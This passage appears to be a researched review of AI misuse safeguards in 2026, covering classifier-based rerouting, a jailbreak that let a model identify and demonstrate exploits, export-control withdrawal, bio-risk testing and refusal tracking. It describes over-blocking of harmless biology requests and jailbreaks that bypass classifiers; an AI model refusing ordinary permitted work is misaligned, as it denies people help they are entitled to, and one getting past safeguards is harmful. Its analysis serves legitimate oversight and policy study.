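Anthropic gave three reasons for the low numbers. It was still early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Several said they were short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

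Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, but that average presumably covers only flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases. Companies repairing their own code did much better, using a publicly available Claude model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. For shared software, there seem to be too few people to check and approve repairs. Users also remain exposed until they install a patch.

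In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He found something "fishy" in a report of so many flaws and so few repairs, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

The complaint about trust is fair, though Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws. The claim that Mythos was no better looks too strong. The UK's AI Security Institute independently found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. Anthropic conceded that public models could already find many flaws. Its new model stood out more for finding the most difficult ones and turning them into working exploits.

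The slow patching mattered because the head start was temporary. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. That estimate may have been too long, given how well GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K3 had done on hacking tests by July. Still, a few months help more in cybersecurity than in biology, because a programmer can often fix a flaw in weeks and send the fix to millions of computers.

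### One model, two versions

Anthropic wrote on 2 June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. A week later, on 9 June, it decided that its own were ready and launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users. Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for months and had doubled the staff assigned to them in the month before the launch, but the quick change still invites suspicion.

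Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5 to screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When they flag one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

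This makes a false alarm less harmful than an outright refusal, since someone with a harmless question still gets a decent answer. Anthropic could therefore set the classifiers to flag a great deal, including most biology and chemistry. They were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate varies widely between users, because a novelist may never trigger them while a security engineer might do so all day.

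The classifiers also screen for distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on Claude's answers. Distillation could help other companies match the model sooner, and they might release their versions without safeguards.

Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the few people who fully beat an earlier Anthropic classifier needed about 50 hours each, and 1,000 hours is only enough for 20 people to try for that long. The UK AI Security Institute had also made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short testing period.

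Anthropic said it was probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. It hoped to make them so slow and expensive to find that it could catch attackers before they used one widely. It began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' data, to help detect attacks spread over many requests.

### Trusted access for defenders

Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards on Mythos 5 and at first let only Glasswing partners use it. It planned a similar programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. Each group would get the abilities its work required, and a hacker who stole a biologist's account would have little use for it.

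OpenAI had started a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individual security professionals could apply by verifying their identity, and companies could request access for a whole team. This could reach far more defenders, including people who work alone, than a list of chosen partners. But an identity check reveals little about what someone intends, so the developer still has to monitor how people use the model.

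Anthropic later took a similar step, expanding its Cyber Verification Program on 6 October. The program lets security professionals apply for models that block less of their work. It now has three tiers, and Glasswing members moved into one called Specialized Access.

### The order to withdraw Fable 5

On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It did so under export controls, which restrict who can receive a technology. The order applied inside and outside the United States, even to Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

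Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

The government feared that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

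Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It believed that withdrawing models over such findings would essentially halt new releases if the same standard applied to every company. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

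Over the next two weeks, Anthropic checked whether the jailbreak gave anyone a new capability. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its least capable. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it concluded that Amazon's method bypassed them only for requests within that margin.

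Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, and most of the public detail comes from the company. But the comparison with other models is the right test, because withdrawing Fable 5 does little to prevent misuse if anyone can get the same help from a model already on the market. Outsiders could also repeat the comparison.

### How access returned

Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, came back first. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give it to "certain trusted partners", Fortune reported, but did not mention Fable 5. A department spokesman, Benno Kass, said the government had worked to keep the country's lead in AI "while safeguarding our security". Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials trusted checks on users more than they trusted classifiers.

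The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic had agreed to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, warn them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in Fortune's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

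Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. The company said that researchers at CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that the new classifier rejects harmless programming tasks more often, so ordinary programmers are inconvenienced by the fix for a gap that had apparently exposed nothing new.

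The government had some reason for caution. Anthropic had switched on safeguards in 2025 because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous, and officials who had just learned of a jailbreak could not immediately rule out a worse one. But their precaution was much more disruptive than Anthropic's, because it took a product from a very large number of people and interrupted defenders' use of Mythos 5. A ban on foreign nationals also matched the danger poorly, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak.

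Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be to justify such a step. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

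The Amazon method would score very low on the first measure. A universal jailbreak that anyone could copy from a website would score high on several measures. The scale would give officials and companies a shared way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, but the same jailbreak will score lower on the first measure as openly available models improve.

### SecureBio's case for preparing biology now

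SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* treats both Glasswing and the government's response to its worries about Fable 5 as improvised. Glasswing gave defenders time, but only because one company chose to hold its model back. The government relied on informal conversations and reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals. SecureBio expects a model to reach a similar point in biology and thinks improvising there would be far more dangerous.

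Warning signs will be harder to recognise in biology. SecureBio expects the danger to increase gradually, with no single obvious threshold, because biological harm also depends on physical work. Newer models are improving overall on its Bio Capabilities Index, which combines several tests into one score, though some score lower than older ones because they refuse more questions.

SecureBio wants the US government to prepare in three ways. First, the government would give independent testers proper access to frontier models by requiring biological tests of any model it buys or deploys. Developers that submitted their models and fixed the problems would get some protection from lawsuits. Second, the government would encourage standard tests so that scores can be compared across models. Third, national rules would replace each company's current policy and keep advanced biological abilities from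 unverified users by default.

The third proposal looks the most useful. Early access for defenders worked in cybersecurity because they could fix the vulnerabilities the model found, but people's vulnerability to a new virus can't be patched like software. Keeping the capability from unvetted users therefore matters more in biology. The rule would also have to cover open-weight releases, and it is hard to see how a developer could verify everyone who downloads a model.

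Anthropic said it had worked with the US government and others to test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. Officials then disagreed with the company about what one new result meant. Better testing would help, but a lack of testing was not the main problem. The trouble in June was caused by the questions of who should declare that a model has crossed a threshold and what should happen next, and SecureBio acknowledges that its proposals do not settle either one.

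A reader of SecureBio's article asked how anyone would show that a model with a higher index score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory. The novice trials suggest that the effect may be small, at least for 2025 models. SecureBio also develops some of the tests it recommends, which is a reason to involve several organisations in setting the standard.

### Testing before release: the Accord and the bills

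The government had begun to build a more regular testing system before the dispute. In May, CAISI agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, and it had renegotiated earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security on 2 June. The news aggregator AskFuzz reports that the resulting framework for testing hacking ability is voluntary and gives officials up to 30 days with a model before its release. The thresholds are classified, which may stop developers from training their models to pass but also prevents the public from checking whether officials apply the same standard to every company.

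On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities, including in cybersecurity and biology, during training and after release. An internal team should check that these controls work, an independent outsider should check them again, and a board committee should make sure the company fixes any problems.

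The Accord creates no new legal requirements. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reported for Axios that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

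Two weeks earlier, a coalition of advocacy groups had told the Senate that voluntary promises were not enough. In a letter published by ARI (2026), one of the groups, the coalition called for binding government standards and for independent auditors to examine models before companies use or release them. The Accord comes closest to these demands on outside auditing, and the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire an external auditor. But an auditor who reports to a company's board cannot stop a release that the board approves.

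Three bills in Congress would give the government that power. None was law on 4 December 2026, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

| Bill | Who would test models | What it would mean for a release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release |
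| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A company would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government could block a dangerous model, but would set no binding safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It would require tests before a company uses a model internally as well as before public release, which matters because a model can be stolen, or cause damage during testing, before any customer has it. It is also the only one with a Republican sponsor. They say the MONITOR Act would make official what the Trump administration already does.

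Anthropic's own position is less clear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for laws requiring testing, auditing and evaluators inside the companies. A month earlier, however, Politico had published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now.

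The SAFE AI Act, the strongest of the bills, would let the Commerce Secretary order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to begin. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, the regular testing system would start in July 2028. Until then, officials could withdraw a model like Fable 5, but they would not have the full set of tests and standards meant to inform that decision.

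## Biology safeguards on the strongest models, June to December 2026

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Dario Amodei warned that biological risks might soon follow the cyber risks of the Mythos models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Because of this concern, Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a weaker Claude model.

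Anthropic explained why two months later in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5 could beat experts at some very complex biological tasks, and the company's assessments showed it could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the person could not find elsewhere. This was a stronger claim than Anthropic made about Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when it said only that it could not rule out this danger.

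The post gives no test scores to support this. The closest published evidence is the trial of Mythos Preview, an earlier model, in which biologists made fewer critical errors with its help but none wrote a complete procedure. Outsiders can see that the models were improving but cannot check how much uplift Anthropic meant by "significant".

Anthropic was also worried about attackers working for states. Its 2025 safeguards mainly aimed to stop novices from making known weapons. This time it cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes, which a frontier model could speed up. A state's scientists would ask questions that look like ordinary research, and much ordinary research involves dangerous material. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril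 came from work on snake venom.

With no clear line to draw, Anthropic could either delay the model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier, or release it immediately with a crude one. It chose to release it immediately. That seems reasonable for a general-purpose model, because most people rarely ask about biology, but it put nearly all of the burden on biologists and doctors.

### What researchers complained about

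The launch drew a backlash from AI researchers once they learned of the rerouting, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. The over-blocking became a running joke, and one observer complained that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

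Professional scientists had a more serious complaint. Anthropic was promoting its models for drug discovery, but HLTH (2026) noted at the launch that only selected biology researchers could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presented the company's results with Mythos and Opus models. It also acknowledged that Anthropic's most capable model blocked life-science research tasks, and called an access programme for scientists one of the company's highest priorities.

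### The August update

On 6 August Anthropic replaced the classifier with a retrained version. It had first spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, or written rules, to describe harmless uses in much more detail, and had asked experts inside and outside the company to comment.

In Anthropic's tests, this change cut biology fallbacks (switches to a weaker model) by about 85%. Fable 5 can now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and it gives health professionals more help with clinical work. Dual-use requests, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design, still go to the weaker model. So do some requests that are very probably harmless, because Anthropic kept a safety margin around the dangerous ones.

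Anthropic did not publish how often the new classifier misses dangerous requests, so the 85% drop in flagged requests is hard to interpret. Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 requests a day, ten of them dangerous, and the new one flags 150. If those 150 include all ten dangerous requests, the new classifier is much better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, but if they include only five, part of the drop came from the classifier being less strict. Anthropic said it had verified that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, which could be true in either case.

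Publishing a classifier's miss rate seems unlikely to help an attacker much, though there may be good reasons to keep some other details secret. OpenAI published a miss rate for ChatGPT agent in 2025. Anthropic also did not say how many biology fallbacks there had been before the update.

According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the updated model's classifiers check everything it reads, including files and web pages, so a user can lose access to Fable over a document they did not write. Anthropic charges for some biology requests even when it blocks them before the model answers, to make probing the safeguards in bulk more expensive. The company says biology is among the categories with the fewest false alarms, but gives no rate.

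### The verification programme

Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026), published on 27 August, announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for a year. The subscriptions are useful to physicists, but they do little for virologists whose questions still go to a weaker model.

The later Life Sciences Verification Program dealt with the complaint more directly. It gives professionals in the field access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work. Researchers could apply for this access through the program by the time of the current Mythos model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public models remain restricted, and Anthropic still does not recommend any version of Fable for professional biology or drug development.

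Anthropic had already made a similar arrangement for cybersecurity, but vetting is probably harder in biology. A security team can show that it owns the software it wants to test, but even an honest biologist's work may be dual-use.

### The September disclosure

On 10 September, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse it had disrupted since December 2025. The report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic believed that no private company had published such evidence before.

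| Work the scientists wanted help with | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|
| A grant application for research that could make a virus more harmful, planned at a military institute | Blocked the requests, though Claude later helped edit some of the project's writing |
| Planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential | Confined the researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models |
| A grant application for research on how certain viruses evade the immune system | Did not block it, and Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour |
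| A catalogue of venom components and software to design new ones | Mostly did not block it |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Mostly did not block it |

The second case is the best evidence that the safeguards worked. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the classifiers on stronger models limited the work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these two models gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis, much less than a stronger model could have given.

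The third case is more awkward because Opus 5 answers the biology questions that Fable 5 blocks. The classifiers allowed the application because it was for research on weakening a virus. Anthropic says Opus 5 lacks Fable 5's biological ability, but Opus 5 still supplied the main hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. Falling back to Opus 5 therefore limits how much help a trained scientist gets, but possibly not by much.

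In the two toxin cases the classifiers worked as designed. Anthropic built them to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, but these researchers were experts working on new molecules that could become either medicines or poisons. One of them told Claude to keep the descriptions of the agents vague in progress reports.

In the first case, Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services. Anthropic banned the accounts in May and told the authorities and other AI companies. The ban had little effect. The operator was back within days, and the platform began sending biology requests to other companies' models that were more likely to answer.

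### What the disclosure leaves uncertain

Nobody outside these projects knows what the scientists intended, and some of the scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic notes that most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Anthropic does not claim that any of the five meant harm. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, in The New York Times, reports that the company withheld the names of people, institutions and countries partly because of this uncertainty. Common Dreams relayed an NBC News report that the company suspected a government link in all five cases.

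Much of this behaviour has innocent explanations. A scientist in a country that Anthropic does not serve has to hide their location to use Claude, even for cancer research. In one 30-day period, Anthropic found about 35 research projects connected with state institutions that it considers adversarial, and most were ordinary civilian science.

The cases are also poor evidence about Anthropic's newest safeguards. ABC7 San Francisco's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) notes that none of the misuse involved Fable or Mythos models, apart from one case of distillation. But in four of the five biology cases, Anthropic discovered or banned the accounts in May, before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic also can't count cases it doesn't catch.

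*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quoted Anthropic's conclusion that its five cases were not evidence of imminent biological threats. It also cited a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who thought the main danger was that AI would help less-skilled people and states. All five cases involved working scientists, which supports the argument that testers should study trained users as well as beginners. The experts could still be right, since novices may give up sooner or leave fewer traces.

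Anthropic concluded that a classifier alone cannot separate good research from bad, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities. The first conclusion is convincing, but whether trusted access is safe depends on how the vetting works. These were real scientists, at least one of them at a credible institution, and a check of their qualifications might have let them through. Anthropic wants to look at the institution as well as the account, and to keep enough data to notice misuse later.

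Others questioned whether a company should make these decisions. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that AI companies were having to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. Representative Greg Casar complained that the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks.

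### An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's next flagship model had such a review from SecureBio, a non-profit, rather than from the government. According to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access on 26 October and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

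SecureBio tested several variants that shared the same underlying model:

- One had its biology classifiers switched off but kept the refusals that OpenAI had trained into the model.
- One, which OpenAI has not released, had neither kind of biology safeguard.
- Three had all the safeguards that the public would get.

Comparing them let SecureBio measure what the model could do and then see which safeguard was stopping it. RAND could not do this in its 2024 study.

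The variant without classifiers scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. The test asks about practical problems in virus laboratories. The variant scored about the same on a newer version that is harder to answer by shortcuts. These scores leave out questions the model refused, so they measure the model's knowledge rather than the help a member of the public could get from it.

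OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in April 2025, so OpenAI's best result rose by about 17 points in 19 months. Most of that rise came before GPT-6.2 Astra, which beat its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, by only about three points. The newer model also did slightly better on questions about human pathogens but worse on two other biology tests. SecureBio saw no distinct jump in ability, so these results don't show a clear point at which a model became dangerous.

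The more important finding came from a SecureBio test that asks the model to carry out a task that could help someone get around a protection against biological misuse. With classifiers off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every time, but the first variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests. Sometimes Astra replaced the dangerous part of a request with something harmless and then helped, but SecureBio warned that the same help could still be useful for the dangerous version.

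The public would probably not have noticed, because the classifiers blocked all of these requests in the variants with full safeguards. The model's own refusals matter when the classifiers fail, or when OpenAI turns them off for a trusted user. If a classifier misses 1% of dangerous requests, 100 out of 10,000 would reach the model, and a model that refuses only 2% of those would answer 98.

OpenAI's updated variant refused every request in the test. The company had corrected the weakness a week after hearing about it and 11 days before launch, which is about as well as pre-release testing can be expected to work. But this was the same test that had exposed the weakness, so the result doesn't show whether OpenAI restored the model's general tendency to refuse such work or fixed only its responses to requests very similar to those SecureBio had reported.

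Anthropic had been less open to outside checking in this area. When it assessed Mythos 5.1, it gave other organisations a nearly final version to review for several risks, such as the model acting on its own. MCNAIR objected that Anthropic had disclosed no such review for chemical and biological weapons, even though it was relying largely on subjective evidence and had become less confident in its conclusion. By the end of November, Anthropic had brought in SecureBio, METR and the consultancy Accenture with "employee-like access".

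### Refusals after release

A pre-release test measures safeguards at one point in time, but developers keep changing them. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports an attempt to track those changes. BioTIER is a set of 542 biology prompts written by PhD-level experts. The prompts fall into three tiers: the most dangerous topics, risky topics that only verified researchers should be able to discuss, and harmless topics, some of which sound close to dangerous ones. A public model should refuse prompts in the first two tiers and answer those in the third.

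| Model | When SecureBio tested it | Risky prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | While preparing its paper on BioTIER | Rose from 46% to 74% | Held steady |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | Stayed near 99% | Rose from 37.3% to 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November | Fell from 88.5% to about 80% | Rose slightly, to between 97% and 99% |

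SecureBio could tell that new or altered classifiers had caused these changes, because automatic blocks had replaced the models' own refusals or the number of automatic blocks had changed. Gemini's refusals had previously all come from the model itself. A customer who read only the documents published at launch would have had badly outdated information about both Gemini's and Grok's safeguards.

The Opus 5.5 result partly fills the gap in Anthropic's August figures. Opus 5.5 has safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1, and within a week it began answering many more harmless questions while refusing almost as many risky ones as before. So Anthropic can reduce false alarms without simply making its classifier less strict, at least on these prompts. A fixed set of prompts does not show how well the classifier would resist someone who keeps rephrasing a question or uses a jailbreak.

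The scores also show that companies differ in how they weigh answering risky prompts against refusing harmless ones. Opus 5.5 would answer about one in 100 risky prompts and refuse about 43 in 100 harmless ones. Grok 4.7 would answer about 20 in 100 risky prompts and refuse two or three in 100 harmless ones. A biology teacher would much prefer Grok, but Anthropic's choice looks better for the rare topics that could lead to a pandemic. Even so, 43 is a lot of harmless questions to refuse, and the rapid improvement suggests that many of those refusals were unnecessary.

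### The pause on new releases

On 30 November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had recently stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause had already delayed some launches. Eadicicco (2026) also reported the decision in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

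Much of the coverage focused on a separate announcement in the same essay. Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The training delay could end in January, while the pause on releases will last until the classifiers are good enough.

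In June Anthropic had faced a similar choice with Fable 5 and released it behind a crude classifier. A very broad classifier is reasonable when the main problem is telling harmless questions from dangerous ones. It is a much weaker safeguard if people can get past it, because a more capable model gives them more help each time they do. Amodei's wording suggests that Anthropic was worried about people getting past its safeguards, although the passage does not specify whether the weakness was in biology, cybersecurity or both.

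The pause appears to go beyond Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to delay only for some models that could automate AI research. But Anthropic has not published the standard its classifiers must meet, so outsiders will not be able to tell whether it ends the pause because the classifiers improved or because competitors were getting ahead.

Anthropic has reassigned staff as well as delaying releases. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that dozens of technical staff had already switched to safety and security work and more than 100 others were following. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected the delays to cost it much.

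In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), whose blog had earlier criticised OpenAI's framework, objected to Anthropic's "Race to the Top", its strategy of leading the industry so that others copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz granted that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but called its best practices "woefully inadequate" and argued that leading the race also makes everyone else go faster.

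Nolan also reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months. On 19 November, when its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, calling for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but argues that Anthropic's example has made other companies safer and that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

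These objections are mostly about whether Anthropic should be building such models at all, which a pause on public releases does not address. As a safeguard against misuse, the pause keeps Anthropic's next models from the public while the classifiers improve. But Fable 5.2 remains on sale, and the pause does not bind OpenAI, which released GPT-6.2 Astra 13 days before Amodei's essay.
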